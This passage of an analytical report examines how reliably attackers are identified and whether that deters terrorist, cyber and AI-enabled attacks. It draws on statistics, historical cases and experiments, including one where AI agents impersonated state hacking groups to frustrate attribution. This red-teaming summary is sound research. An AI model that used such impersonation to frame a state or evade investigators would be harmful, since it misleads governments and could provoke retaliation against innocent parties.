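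Doubt about the evidence is harder to dismiss, because a name in a database falls well short of the proof a government might want before it destroys a country. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) warns that attribution can be controversial and indefinite, especially where a state may be involved. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender that gains little from retaliating must be very sure who attacked before it does so. Lieber and Press expect much better evidence after a nuclear attack, because the investigation would be unprecedented. The United States had firmly traced September 11 to al-Qaida well before the group claimed it, although the evidence available before the attack had been scattered and ambiguous.

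A potential sponsor also can't count on its victim to wait for proof before retaliating. The United States invaded Iraq partly out of fear that Iraq might one day give weapons to terrorists. The invasion makes the threat of retaliation more believable, but it also suggests that a country might be attacked for something it did not do, and so have less to gain from restraint.

Attribution has little effect on attackers who expect to die or intend to claim the attack. The count, like Pape's data on suicide attacks, leaves out attacks that threats prevented, so even a rate of 97% does not show how many attackers the fear of identification deters. Lieber and Press's argument concerns the government that would supply the bomb, so it does not depend on attribution deterring the bombers. It does not cover a group that obtains a weapon without a government's help.

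### How often victims identify hackers

Computer attacks are a better comparison for most of what a restricted AI defender would face. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project, collects public reports of politically significant attacks. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

In 2023 the project recorded 895 new operations, some of which had started in earlier years. *2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues, 2024) reports that 65% of them had at least one public attribution. That is higher than the overall rate for terrorism, but 45% of the attributions were the attackers' own claims. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, advertise their attacks to pressure the victim, and politically motivated hackers want publicity. Security companies made another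 35% of the attributions, and the attacked countries' governments made only 12%.

The rate falls sharply, to between 32% and 42% of operations, when the attackers' own claims are excluded. There were 580 operations with an attribution and 295 claims by attackers, so someone else named the culprit in at least 285 operations, and in at most 379, the total number of attributions made by others.

An attribution may also fail to show where the attacker is based. In 26% of the operations, the public knew something about the attacker, often a gang's name, but not which country it worked from. Only 39% had both an attribution and a known country.

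| Attacks | Share |
|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks worldwide: attacker identified | 40–45% |
| Terrorist attacks with more than 100 deaths: attacker identified | 73% |
| Terrorist attacks with ten or more deaths on US or major allied territory: attacker identified | 97% |
| Cyber operations recorded in 2023: any public attribution | 65% |
| The same operations: attribution by someone other than the attacker | 32–42% |
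| The same operations: attacker's country known | 39% |

More recent figures for the European Union show no higher rate of identification. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, counted 179 operations against targets in member states in 2025 and described most incidents as unattributed. Ransomware was an exception. Of 41 attacks, 23 were publicly linked to a named group, but mostly without a country of origin.

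Governments are especially reluctant to name attackers. In 2023 the British government attributed 17% of the recorded operations against targets in its country, the American government 11% and the German government 3%. They may know more than they publish, so these figures probably understate the share they could act on. But the records omit attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and counting them would lower every rate in the table.

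Attribution is also slow. For operations recorded in 2023, it came an average of ten months after the attack began. Attackers who named themselves did so within about a month. Security companies took nearly 11 months, and the governments of the countries attacked took about two months longer. A few very long investigations raise these averages. Most attributions since 2022 have come within four months, but some have taken 50 months or more, according to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*. The average has fallen since 2020 for attacks on EU members, but Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp caution in *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* that this is partly because more attackers publicly claim their attacks.

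Much of the delay in identifying attackers comes before anyone starts looking for them. Break-ins where the intruder gained access but did nothing further took an average of 12.8 months to become public, compared with two months for disruptive attacks. A defending AI that found quiet intruders early and preserved the evidence could shorten many investigations, even if it couldn't attack anyone.

Even a correct attribution rarely leads to punishment. Of the 895 operations, 12% drew a political response, usually a statement or a warning, and 16.5% drew a legal one, usually the opening of an investigation. A few led to arrests. Two, or about one in 450, led to economic sanctions. If sanctions were the only punishment, they would deter an attacker only if it expected them to hurt about 450 times as much as it gained from the attack. Most of these operations were too minor to justify sanctions,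 so the ratio would be very different for an attack that killed people. Still, the low rate of sanctions helps explain why below-threshold attacks continue.

### What an AI-enabled attack shares with a nuclear one

An AI-enabled attack that killed hundreds of people would set off the kind of investigation Lieber and Press describe. Computer attacks show signs of the same link between harm and investigative effort. Bendiek, Bund and Kerttunen (2024), in *The Attribution Dividend*, report that investigators attribute sabotage more often than other kinds of operation, possibly because visible damage creates public pressure and makes the attacker's purpose easier to see. However, attacks that require more skill take longer to attribute. Operations that used a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the defenders, took 15 months to attribute, about five months longer than the rest. If AI makes such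 flaws easier to find, more attackers may be able to delay attribution this way.

Investigators might also have less evidence to find. Phone intercepts and informants work because terrorists talk to one another, but someone who plans an attack alone with an AI system has no accomplice who could be overheard or inform on him. The 97% rate comes from a period when killing many people usually required a group, so it may not apply to lone attackers who use AI.

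The list of suspects would also be long, unless the attack was so difficult that only a few states could have carried it out. Lieber and Press could start from a single country, whereas *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn) recorded 16,382 attacks since 2014 by 1,431 different attackers. Criminals were responsible for 74.5% and politically motivated hackers for 13.2%.

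Rare materials are the feature that an AI-enabled attack is most likely to lack. Enriched uranium is hard to make and leaves physical traces, while anyone can copy a program without the original going missing. The most capable AI models are a partial exception, because training them takes more computing power than most organisations have. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also keep records of who used it. But once a model is available to download, attackers can run it on their own machines, where the developer has no records. A biological attack would fall in between, since the attacker would still need a laboratory and physical samples.

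Copying also undermines the argument about trusted partners. A state that gives away one of its few bombs has to choose a group it knows well. But it could give an AI hacking tool to a hundred strangers through an anonymous account, and none of them could identify the sponsor if arrested. The state would lose control over the targets. That might be too dangerous with a weapon that could spread back to its own networks, but the state might accept it for ordinary sabotage.

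Investigators already find it hard to link a group of hackers to its sponsor. NoName057(16), the most active group against EU targets in 2025, appeared in March 2022, and early assessments described it as a group of pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025 the United States and its partners concluded that an organisation set up on behalf of the Kremlin had created it. Identifying the group was easy because it claimed its attacks, but linking it to the Russian state took more than three and a half years.

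There is no comparable attribution rate for AI-enabled attacks. Harry and colleagues say they will explore ways to track these attacks in future versions of their database, but for now researchers have to judge from individual cases.

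## Historical cases: attackers named late, wrongly or without effect

In each of the five cases below, investigators suspected the wrong party, took years to name the right one, or named it without much effect. Small actors carried out three of the attacks and states carried out the other two. Such cases can show what a government does while it is still unsure who attacked, which average identification rates don't.

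### Aum Shinrikyo, 1995

Aum Shinrikyo was a cult with roughly 10,000 members in Japan, a compound near Mount Fuji and trained chemists. On March 20, 1995, five members punctured bags of the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Police already suspected the cult of a February kidnapping, and about 2,500 officers raided its buildings two days after the attack.

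Japanese police were much slower to act against the cult Aum Shinrikyo after its 1994 sarin attack than after its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had reported the gas and whose wife was in a coma because of it. That autumn they found traces of a sarin by-product in soil near the cult's compound, but they did not raid the compound until after the subway attack.

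The threat of punishment did not deter Aum, although the cult had land and money to lose and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who could call off an attack. For years it had little reason to fear punishment. In 1989 its members killed a lawyer who was campaigning against it, along with his wife and baby son, and the case stayed unsolved for almost six years. By March 1995 the leaders expected a police raid, and so expected punishment whatever they did, much as Japan's government had in 1941. A Japanese court later found that they attacked the subway to disrupt the raid.

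The raids did not stop the attacks either. In May, when many members were already in custody, others left a device for producing cyanide gas in a busy Tokyo station. Staff put it out in time. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

Aum was a small actor, but police knew where to find it before the subway attack. Better attribution after the Matsumoto attack might have led them to arrest the leaders in time, but that would have been denial, which prevents an attack directly rather than deterring it with the threat of punishment. The death toll was limited because the sarin was impure and the punctured bags spread it badly.

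### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified American military systems. Officials suspected Iraq for two reasons, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections, and the intruders had reached logistics and administrative systems needed to deploy them. Some of the traffic had also passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), an internal memo, describes the Pentagon's "major concerns" about the scale and timing of the intrusions. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

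The intruders were two teenagers from Cloverdale, California, and Ehud Tenenbaum, an Israeli teenager who guided them. The deputy defence secretary had called their work the most organised and systematic attack yet on American military systems. But The Register (2000) reported that they used a well-known flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

According to the FBI's *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (1998), the Air Force reported the intrusions on February 3. Investigators obtained a court order to intercept the intruders' data, and on February 25 they searched the two Californians' homes. Both boys confessed in front of their parents and gave information about the Israeli. Identification took 22 days, compared with an average of ten months for computer attacks recorded in 2023.

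The investigation could still have been too slow. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, settled the inspections dispute with Iraq on February 23, two days before the searches. If the talks had failed earlier, the United States might have gone to war while its officials still thought Iraq had broken into their networks.

The two Californians received probation. Tenenbaum was also prosecuted, but in 2008 Canadian police arrested him over a bank-card fraud. The American government responded mainly by reorganising itself, creating a centre at the FBI that brought together investigators from several agencies.

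No threat against Iraq could have deterred these attackers. A threat to prosecute might have deterred them if they had expected to be caught, since they had homes, parents and no cause to die for. Installing the repair would have stopped them whether or not they expected to be caught.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

A few weeks after September 11, letters containing anthrax spores reached American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and praised Allah, so suspicion fell first on al-Qaida. Some politicians and news reports also pointed to Iraq.

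Investigators later turned to American scientists. In August 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, a "person of interest". Hatfill had nothing to do with the anthrax letters, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

In August 2008, almost seven years after the first anthrax letters, the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had killed himself a week earlier, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. Ivins was an anthrax expert who had helped the FBI analyse the spores, and genetic tests had linked them to a flask in his care. But a National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and no court tested the rest of the case.

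Few investigations have had more resources. Agents conducted more than 10,000 interviews on six continents. They struggled because the attacker probably had no accomplices who could talk, and because he worked among the people investigators would consult.

If the FBI was right, Ivins was a lone anonymous attacker who had much to lose and tried to look like a foreign terrorist. The prospect of being identified quickly might have deterred him. Instead, the main protection came from measures that did not require knowing who the attacker was, such as antibiotics for exposed people and irradiation of mail to government offices.

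### Sony Pictures, 2014

On November 24, 2014, attackers put a picture of a skeleton on computer screens at the film studio Sony Pictures and wiped several hard drives. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace then published stolen films, emails and employees' health records. The group's demands changed over time, according to *North Korea and the Sony Hack* (Haggard and Lindsay, 2015). An early note had asked for money, but on December 8 the group told Sony not to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. On December 16 it threatened cinemas that planned to show the film, and Sony suspended the release the next day.

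Investigators suspected North Korea almost immediately. The code resembled software from earlier attacks on South Korea, and North Korea had complained about the film to Washington and the United Nations that summer. The FBI named North Korea on December 19, 25 days after the attack. President Obama repeated the accusation, becoming the first American president to publicly blame a state for a cyberattack.

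Many security experts did not believe him. Some suspected disgruntled employees, and others suspected a false flag. In *Attack Attribution and Cyber Conflict*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it a little frightening that such a dispute could happen, because it meant that outsiders could not easily tell a couple of people in a basement from a government with a large army. Edwards and colleagues note that the doubts lasted until more evidence emerged. The government may have had much better evidence than it first published, since leaked documents show that the National Security Agency had been tracking North Korean hackers.

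In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten officials. Haggard and Lindsay call these sanctions largely symbolic because North Korea was already under heavy sanctions. The country also had only 1,024 internet addresses, which left little to attack in return.

The Guardians of Peace went quiet on December 18, and Haggard and Lindsay suggest that fear of American retaliation may have been one reason. Given the timing, it is at least as likely that the group stopped because it had got what it wanted, since Sony had cancelled the film's release the day before and the FBI had not yet accused North Korea. Fear better explains why the group stayed quiet after Sony released the film anyway.

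If North Korea feared punishment after the Sony attack, the fear did not last. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the attack and said his team had also stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and released WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017. The United States had identified a state it could punish, but the punishment was too light to matter.

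### The Winter Olympics, 2018

A cyberattack shut down the website, wireless network and ticketing system of the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on February 9, 2018. Technicians restored most services by the next morning. Baliga and colleagues cite American officials who said that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had used North Korean internet addresses to divert suspicion.

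The program itself was also misleading. Security companies found resemblances to North Korean, Chinese and Russian tools. In March the Russian company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged a hidden record of how the program was built, so that it matched the work of North Korean hackers. Russia seemed to have more of a motive than North Korea, which had sent athletes and Kim Jong Un's sister to the Games, while Russian athletes could not compete under their own flag because of a doping scandal.

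On February 24, 15 days after the attack, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials blamed the GRU. But the United States made no formal accusation until October 2020, when it charged six GRU officers in the same indictment that covered NotPetya. The officers were in Russia, beyond the reach of an American court. On the day of the indictment, the British government said that the GRU had also carried out reconnaissance against organisers of the next Summer Games in Tokyo, so the 2018 press reports had evidently not deterred the agency.

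According to Baliga and colleagues, North Korea was a good disguise for Russia in this attack because people already suspected it after the attack on Sony. North Korea was a known state that others could hold responsible, which exposed it to blame for something it had not done, while Russia gained at least a few weeks of doubt about who was behind the attack.

### Do higher stakes bring better attribution?

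| Attack | Harm | Early suspects | Identified attacker | Time taken | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | At least 13 deaths | Aum | Aum | 2 days | 13 executions, for this and other crimes |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Intrusions into military systems | Iraq | Three teenagers | 22 days | Probation for two |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths | Al-Qaida, Iraq, Hatfill | Ivins, according to the FBI | Almost 7 years | None; he died before charges |
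| Sony, 2014 | Stolen files, wiped computers | North Korea | North Korea | 25 days | Sanctions |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | Hours of disruption | North Korea, China, Russia | Russia's GRU | 15 days in the press, 32 months officially | Charges against six officers |

Jon Lindsay, who co-wrote the Sony study, argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that anonymity mainly protects minor attacks. In his formal model, both sides' costs depend on the value of the target. Like Lieber and Press, he expects victims of serious attacks to investigate more thoroughly, and he thinks they are more willing to retaliate. Valuable targets are also harder to attack, because they tend to be complicated and the attacker has to deceive their defenders for longer. Lindsay therefore expects many small anonymous attacks and few large ones.

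An attacker's risk of exposure can grow quickly with the number of steps in an operation. Suppose each step independently has a 2% chance of leaving a clue that gives the attacker away. The chance of staying hidden is 98% after one step but only 13% after 100.

An attack's complexity also narrows the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and probably a set of the same centrifuges to practise on, as Rid and Buchanan point out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), and no group of amateurs had either.

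The Sony attack supports another of Lindsay's claims, that deception gets in the way of coercion. Attackers who want to force a concession have to say what it is, and the demand can suggest who they are. Few people other than North Korea's rulers cared whether *The Interview* reached cinemas. The Solar Sunrise teenagers demanded nothing, so investigators had no such clue and wrongly suspected Iraq.

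The anthrax letters fit Lindsay's argument badly. The stakes were very high and the government made every effort to find the attacker, yet identification took far longer than for any other attack in the table. Lindsay was writing about computers, so this does not refute him, but it shows that his argument depends on large attacks being complicated. One person with the right training and access to a flask of anthrax spores could kill five people, close Senate offices and frighten a country, in far fewer steps than Stuxnet required. The case with the worst attribution is also the closest of the five to the weapon that Bostrom imagines a single person making.

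The computer attacks are weaker evidence for him than they look. All three did modest damage, and investigators still found the likely culprit within about a month. The attacks came during a military crisis, a dispute over free speech and an international ceremony, and investigators may have succeeded because each attack alarmed a government more than the damage alone would justify. If so, an attack's political importance matters more to attribution than the harm it does, which is close to what Rid and Buchanan argue.

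### Attribution as a judgement

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve, and write that it "is what states make of it". In their account, each step relies more on judgement than the one before. Technical analysts work out how the intruders got in. Other analysts combine those findings with intelligence and political context to work out what kind of operation it was. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why.

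Investigators in the Solar Sunrise case were right that the traffic passed through Emirnet, but wrong to infer from the route and the date that a government was behind it. Rid and Buchanan illustrate the danger of preconceptions with an invented case in which Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. Political Science Now's *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* describes research finding that members of the public who are unsure who carried out a cyberattack also tend to blame familiar enemies.

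Better sources can correct a bad inference. Rid and Buchanan's main example is Moonlight Maze, a large series of thefts from American government networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators also used intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial photographs of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They eventually traced the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can gather enough evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with much certainty. The Olympics case partly supports this. American intelligence officials reached their conclusion before Kaspersky published its proof of the forgery, though outsiders had more reason to trust a proof they could check.

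According to Rid and Buchanan, the quality of attribution depends on resources, time and the attacker's skill. A government decides how much to spend on an investigation, and then whether the result is good enough to act on. This explains the Aum case, in which Japanese police had chemical evidence against the cult months before the subway attack but lacked the will to act on it. It also explains the 32 months between the first reports about the Olympics and the formal charges.

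The anthrax case shows the limits of political will. Pressure for a result may even have done harm, since the attorney general publicly named Hatfill without evidence to charge him. Rid and Buchanan would probably answer that the attacker was skilled and the evidence scarce. That is reasonable, but their account includes so many factors that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. This makes it more useful for advising investigators than for predicting how long they will take.

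The Dutch government expects publicly naming attackers to help, according to Egloff in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, because a state that has to answer for its actions will calculate differently from one that can stay anonymous. Rid and Buchanan found that exposure does disrupt operations. The people behind Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After the American company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military unit in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days, then resumed but stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after the report. Rid and Buchanan feared that attackers who never suffered serious consequences would stop worrying about being caught. The later conduct of North Korea and the GRU is consistent with this.

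### Attacks missing from the record

These five attacks are a poor sample because they are famous. People remember Solar Sunrise because investigators suspected a hostile state when the culprits were teenagers. A case where police correctly arrested the obvious suspect would be less memorable, so investigators probably go wrong at first less often than this list suggests.

Deterrence also failed in all five cases, so, like the counts, they leave out attacks that threats prevented. This matters most for Lindsay's theory, which predicts that large anonymous attacks will be rare. They have been rare, but that could be because attackers feared discovery or because few people had both the wish and the ability to carry them out. The five cases don't show which explanation is right, and if the ability became common, only the fear of discovery would still offer protection.

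Attacks that nobody recognised are also missing from the historical record. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that their most convincing evidence came from attackers who made mistakes, and that governments keep much of the best attribution work secret. Baliga and colleagues credit European researchers, rather than Iran, with discovering Stuxnet after it had spread to computers around the world.

Biological attacks can go unrecognised even when many people fall ill. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people sick. Health officials investigated and blamed poor hygiene among the staff. They learned the truth a year later, after the commune's leader fell out with some of his followers and accused them in public.

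## Experiments: imitation by AI, and how people respond to doubt

Experiments allow comparisons that are impossible with real attacks, though only in artificial settings. For example, nobody can rerun the attack on the Winter Olympics with a different culprit to see whether investigators reach a different answer. Recent experiments test how well AI can copy or recognise an attacker's habits, and how people want to respond when they are unsure whom to blame.

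### AI agents that imitate state hackers

Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes a catalogue called ATT&CK that lists the techniques each known hacking group has used. If an intruder's methods match one group's list, analysts have a reason to suspect that group. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested whether AI could produce such a match on demand. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group that usually works for a state.)

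They used the catalogue to write instructions for imitating five groups. Three work for Russian intelligence agencies, one for China and one for North Korea. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 imitated each group on two test networks. One network resembled a technology company's and had about 20 machines. The other, built for a military intelligence exercise, had about 15 machines divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency, with separate firewalls. A second AI defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare. The defender was Opus 4.6 in half of the 20 runs and a much smaller model in the other half. Each run lasted about six hours.

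The attackers broke into the business network in all ten runs and took over between two and 12 machines. On the military network, they took over no machines in nine of the ten runs. In the other run they captured two, but only after the defender's session had ended, and Balassone and colleagues count that run as a narrow success for the defence.

| Group the AI played | Country | Business machines lost by Opus 4.6 | Business machines lost by the smaller model | Share of observed techniques on the group's list |
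|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Russia | 6 | 12 | 71% |
| APT29 | Russia | 3 | 6 | 80% |
| APT41 | China | 4 | 11 | 64% |
| Sandworm | Russia | 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 8 | 10 | 55% |

The last column covers only the business network. On the military network the attackers rarely got far enough to show any distinctive habits.

Preparation mattered more than quick detection. The most useful step a defender took was changing the default passwords on its security tools before the attack began. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the run where the defender lost the most machines. The value of preparation is encouraging for a restricted AI defender, because it can change passwords and help divide a network without any skill at attacking. Some defenders also harmed their own side, which is a reason to keep people supervising them. One locked itself out, and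 another left a readable password in a file that the attacker found.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network determined which side won. Two networks that differed in many other ways are too few to establish that. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an unopposed AI needed about four hours to take the business network and about 48 for the military one. Six hours may have been too short to take the military network, although Balassone and colleagues report that the attackers had run out of new approaches well before the end.

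### Does attribution by technique collapse?

They conclude more broadly that the agents could plausibly pass for the real groups. An individual with the right model could then look like a state, and attribution based on techniques would fail.

The match rates do not establish this, mainly because there is no baseline. Guessing passwords and exploiting a flaw in a public-facing program are on all five lists, so any competent intruder would partly match each one. Balassone and colleagues did not run an agent without a role or report how well the agent playing Lazarus matched the list for APT28. If an agent with no role also scored 55% against the Lazarus list, the instructions to imitate Lazarus added nothing.

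Other results in the same paper suggest that the assigned roles changed the agents' behavior rather little. Every run began with the same few techniques, and differences between the roles appeared only late in an attack. In eight of the ten runs on the business network, the attackers took over the defender's own management software, which none of the five groups habitually does. The agents did not build their own malware or try to destroy forensic evidence, although several of the real groups are known for hiding their traces. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles".

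The paper therefore argues both that the imitation is good enough to frame a state and that AI attacks are too generic to identify anyone. The first problem would lead investigators to an innocent party, and the second would leave them without a suspect.

The agents also took their instructions from the same public pages that supplied the answers. This is partly fair, because a real impostor would read those pages too. But investigators keep unpublished details about the groups they follow, and the experiment did not test whether an agent could copy those. The most direct test would have been to give the records to analysts and ask them to name the attacker, but nobody did this.

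A real investigation would also have evidence that the test networks could not supply, such as rented servers, payments, informants and intercepted messages. In the Olympics case, misleading code did not stop American intelligence officials from blaming Russia.

The scoring had weaknesses too. Opus 4.6 classified the techniques it had used itself, and a person then checked its work. The lead authors are from Alias Robotics, which built the agents' software and the smaller defending model, though the paper declares no competing interests. A preliminary repeat with different software found similar match rates for APT28 and APT29, but the developers of that software also co-wrote the paper.

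There is good support for the narrower conclusion that a partial match with a published list is now weak evidence, because anyone with a capable model can easily produce one. How much this weakens deterrence depends on what other evidence investigators have. In the earlier invented example, losing evidence that was right nine times out of ten raised the state's rate of attack from 43% to 68%.

If AI attackers behave alike, their behaviour may also reveal which AI they are. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that a defender can place in its own network to identify an attacking model and its harness, the software that lets it run commands. The traps give the agent something to interact with while it pursues its own goal, so they do not depend on tricking it into obeying hidden instructions. When the researchers told agents to conceal their identity, the names the agents gave became less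 reliable, but their other text still helped identify the model.

Investigators who know which model an attacker used also know which company to ask for records, unless the attacker downloaded the model, but they can't identify the attacker from the model alone.

### AI as an investigator

AI might also help to identify attackers. The best-known negative result is from *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, in which Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three models from 2024 on 350 real reports about attacks by 86 groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, while earlier tests had used single sentences or paragraphs.

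The models picked out the right group in 87–89% of reports. They found both the group and the start date of its campaign in only 72–77%. In another task, the models had to recall facts about a group given its name and description, and they gave the right country 70–78% of the time. Extra training on examples usually made the results worse.

Mezzi and colleagues call the models inconsistent and overconfident. The evidence for inconsistency is thin, because when they repeated each question ten times, scores varied by at most two percentage points for reading reports and six for recalling facts. They measured confidence for only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text in its answers. That confidence was off by an average of 16 percentage points for a group's name and 19 for a group's country. These figures show that the model's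 confidence was unreliable, but they don't show that it was always too high, because they measure only the size of the error and not its direction.

The tests are also weak evidence of whether AI can solve a case, since most of the reports already named the culprit. *AURA* (2025) comes closer, with a system of cooperating AI agents that infers who was responsible from an attack's behaviour and context. With GPT-4o, the system named the right group on its first attempt in 63% of cases, out of more than 150 known groups. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it named the right country in 83% of cases, and the right country was always among its first two answers. These percentages all match whole numbers of cases out of 30, which suggests a test of about 30 cases. If so, the true rate for naming groups could be anywhere from about 46% to 78%.

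An impostor would try to exploit this kind of system. If an AI names a country because the attack fits a familiar pattern, copying that pattern may be enough to make it name the wrong country.

Newer models are more capable, and researchers have built more realistic tests for them. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists CFA-Bench, which tests AI agents on attribution in controlled forensic scenarios. But a more capable model does not always detect its own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026) asked six recent models to match three answers to their authors' ages.

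| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Three other models | 23–35% | 73–88% |

Random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Fable 5's confidence was too low, while the last three models reported very high confidence in answers that were no more accurate than guesses. If a government that retaliates only when it is more than 70% sure of the culprit had relied on those three models' confidence, it would have acted, usually against the wrong party. Guessing someone's age is very different from tracing an intrusion, so the figures do not apply directly to attribution. They do show that a government should test a model on solved cases before it trusts the model's confidence.

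### How the public responds to doubt

Identifying the attacker deters nobody unless the victim is willing to act. Researchers have studied that willingness mainly through survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare the groups' answers.

In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported that Americans were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. They called this difference a firebreak, which helps keep a cyber conflict from becoming an armed one. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), note that the reason for the difference is unclear, since cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects.

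Their own experiment varied the kind of attack, the damage, and the certainty and speed of attribution. They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the damage. The covertness of the attack, meaning how certain the attribution was and when it came, mattered most.

Other experiments have produced different results about the effect of damage. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans generally prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but that support for harsher responses grows with the harm. They also found more support for retaliating against a state or a terrorist organisation than against unaffiliated individuals. The public may therefore demand less retaliation against lone attackers, even when the victim knows who they are.

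Doubt about the attacker's identity reduces support for retaliation, but not equally for every suspect. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to attacks, varying the suspected country and the certainty of the attribution. Lower certainty reduced support more when the suspect was an ally, because respondents gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than they did rivals. This gives an impostor another reason to imitate a country the victim already distrusts, since the public will ask for less proof.

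These surveys measure political pressure on leaders, which can differ greatly from what leaders decide. Miller, Nickel and Roussi, in *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war*, report a poll in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain. Most people agreed that a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids is an act of war, including 73% of Canadians. NATO governments have been much more restrained and rarely impose even economic sanctions. The comparison is rough because the attacks in the poll were far worse than most real ones, but predicting government behaviour from these answers would still overestimate retaliation.

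### When the sponsor is known

In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed people closer to military decisions. They recruited 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, nearly all of whom should become officers. Each cadet read about an armed or cyber attack in Somalia with casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor. The cadets then chose one response from a list ranging from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

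When the Iranian army was responsible, 27% of the cadets chose an armed attack on Iran. Only 7% did when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the group had strong ties to Iran. Most preferred to attack the insurgents instead.

The story named the sponsor, so better attribution could not have closed the gap between those shares. If they were the real chances of retaliation, and an armed attack in response would do Iran 100 units of harm, using a proxy instead of its own army would weaken deterrence by cutting the expected harm from 27 units to 7. Iran would gain from an attack worth 15 units to it only if a proxy carried it out. One cadet thought the United States might not be able to prove Iran's backing and would look wrong if it attacked Iran. Others worried about starting a larger war.

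Sukin and Hedgecock mainly argue that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but milder. They counted a response as escalation if it moved from a cyberattack to armed force, or from a proxy to the state behind it. By that measure, 41% of the cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5% after an armed one.

Much of that difference comes from how they counted escalation. After an armed attack by the Iranian army, no response on the list could count as escalation. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and compare their results with random choice. Random choice would have produced escalation in 43% of answers after a cyberattack by Iran's proxies and 29% after an armed attack by them. The actual figures were 54% and 9%. Some of the effect is therefore real, but it is much smaller than the gap between 41% and 5% suggests.

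The experiment also tests the idea of a firebreak. About a third of the cadets would have answered a cyberattack with armed force, while only 12% would have answered an armed attack with a cyberattack. This result fits poorly with the view in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) that cyber operations have tended to give great powers a way out of a crisis. However, the cyberattack in the Somali story caused casualties, which few real cyberattacks do.

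Cadets are more hawkish than civilians and will not decide whether to attack Iran, so the experiment is more informative about the limited responses that junior officers might choose or recommend. It covers one country and one small attack, and none of the cadets faced the consequences of their choice.

### War games

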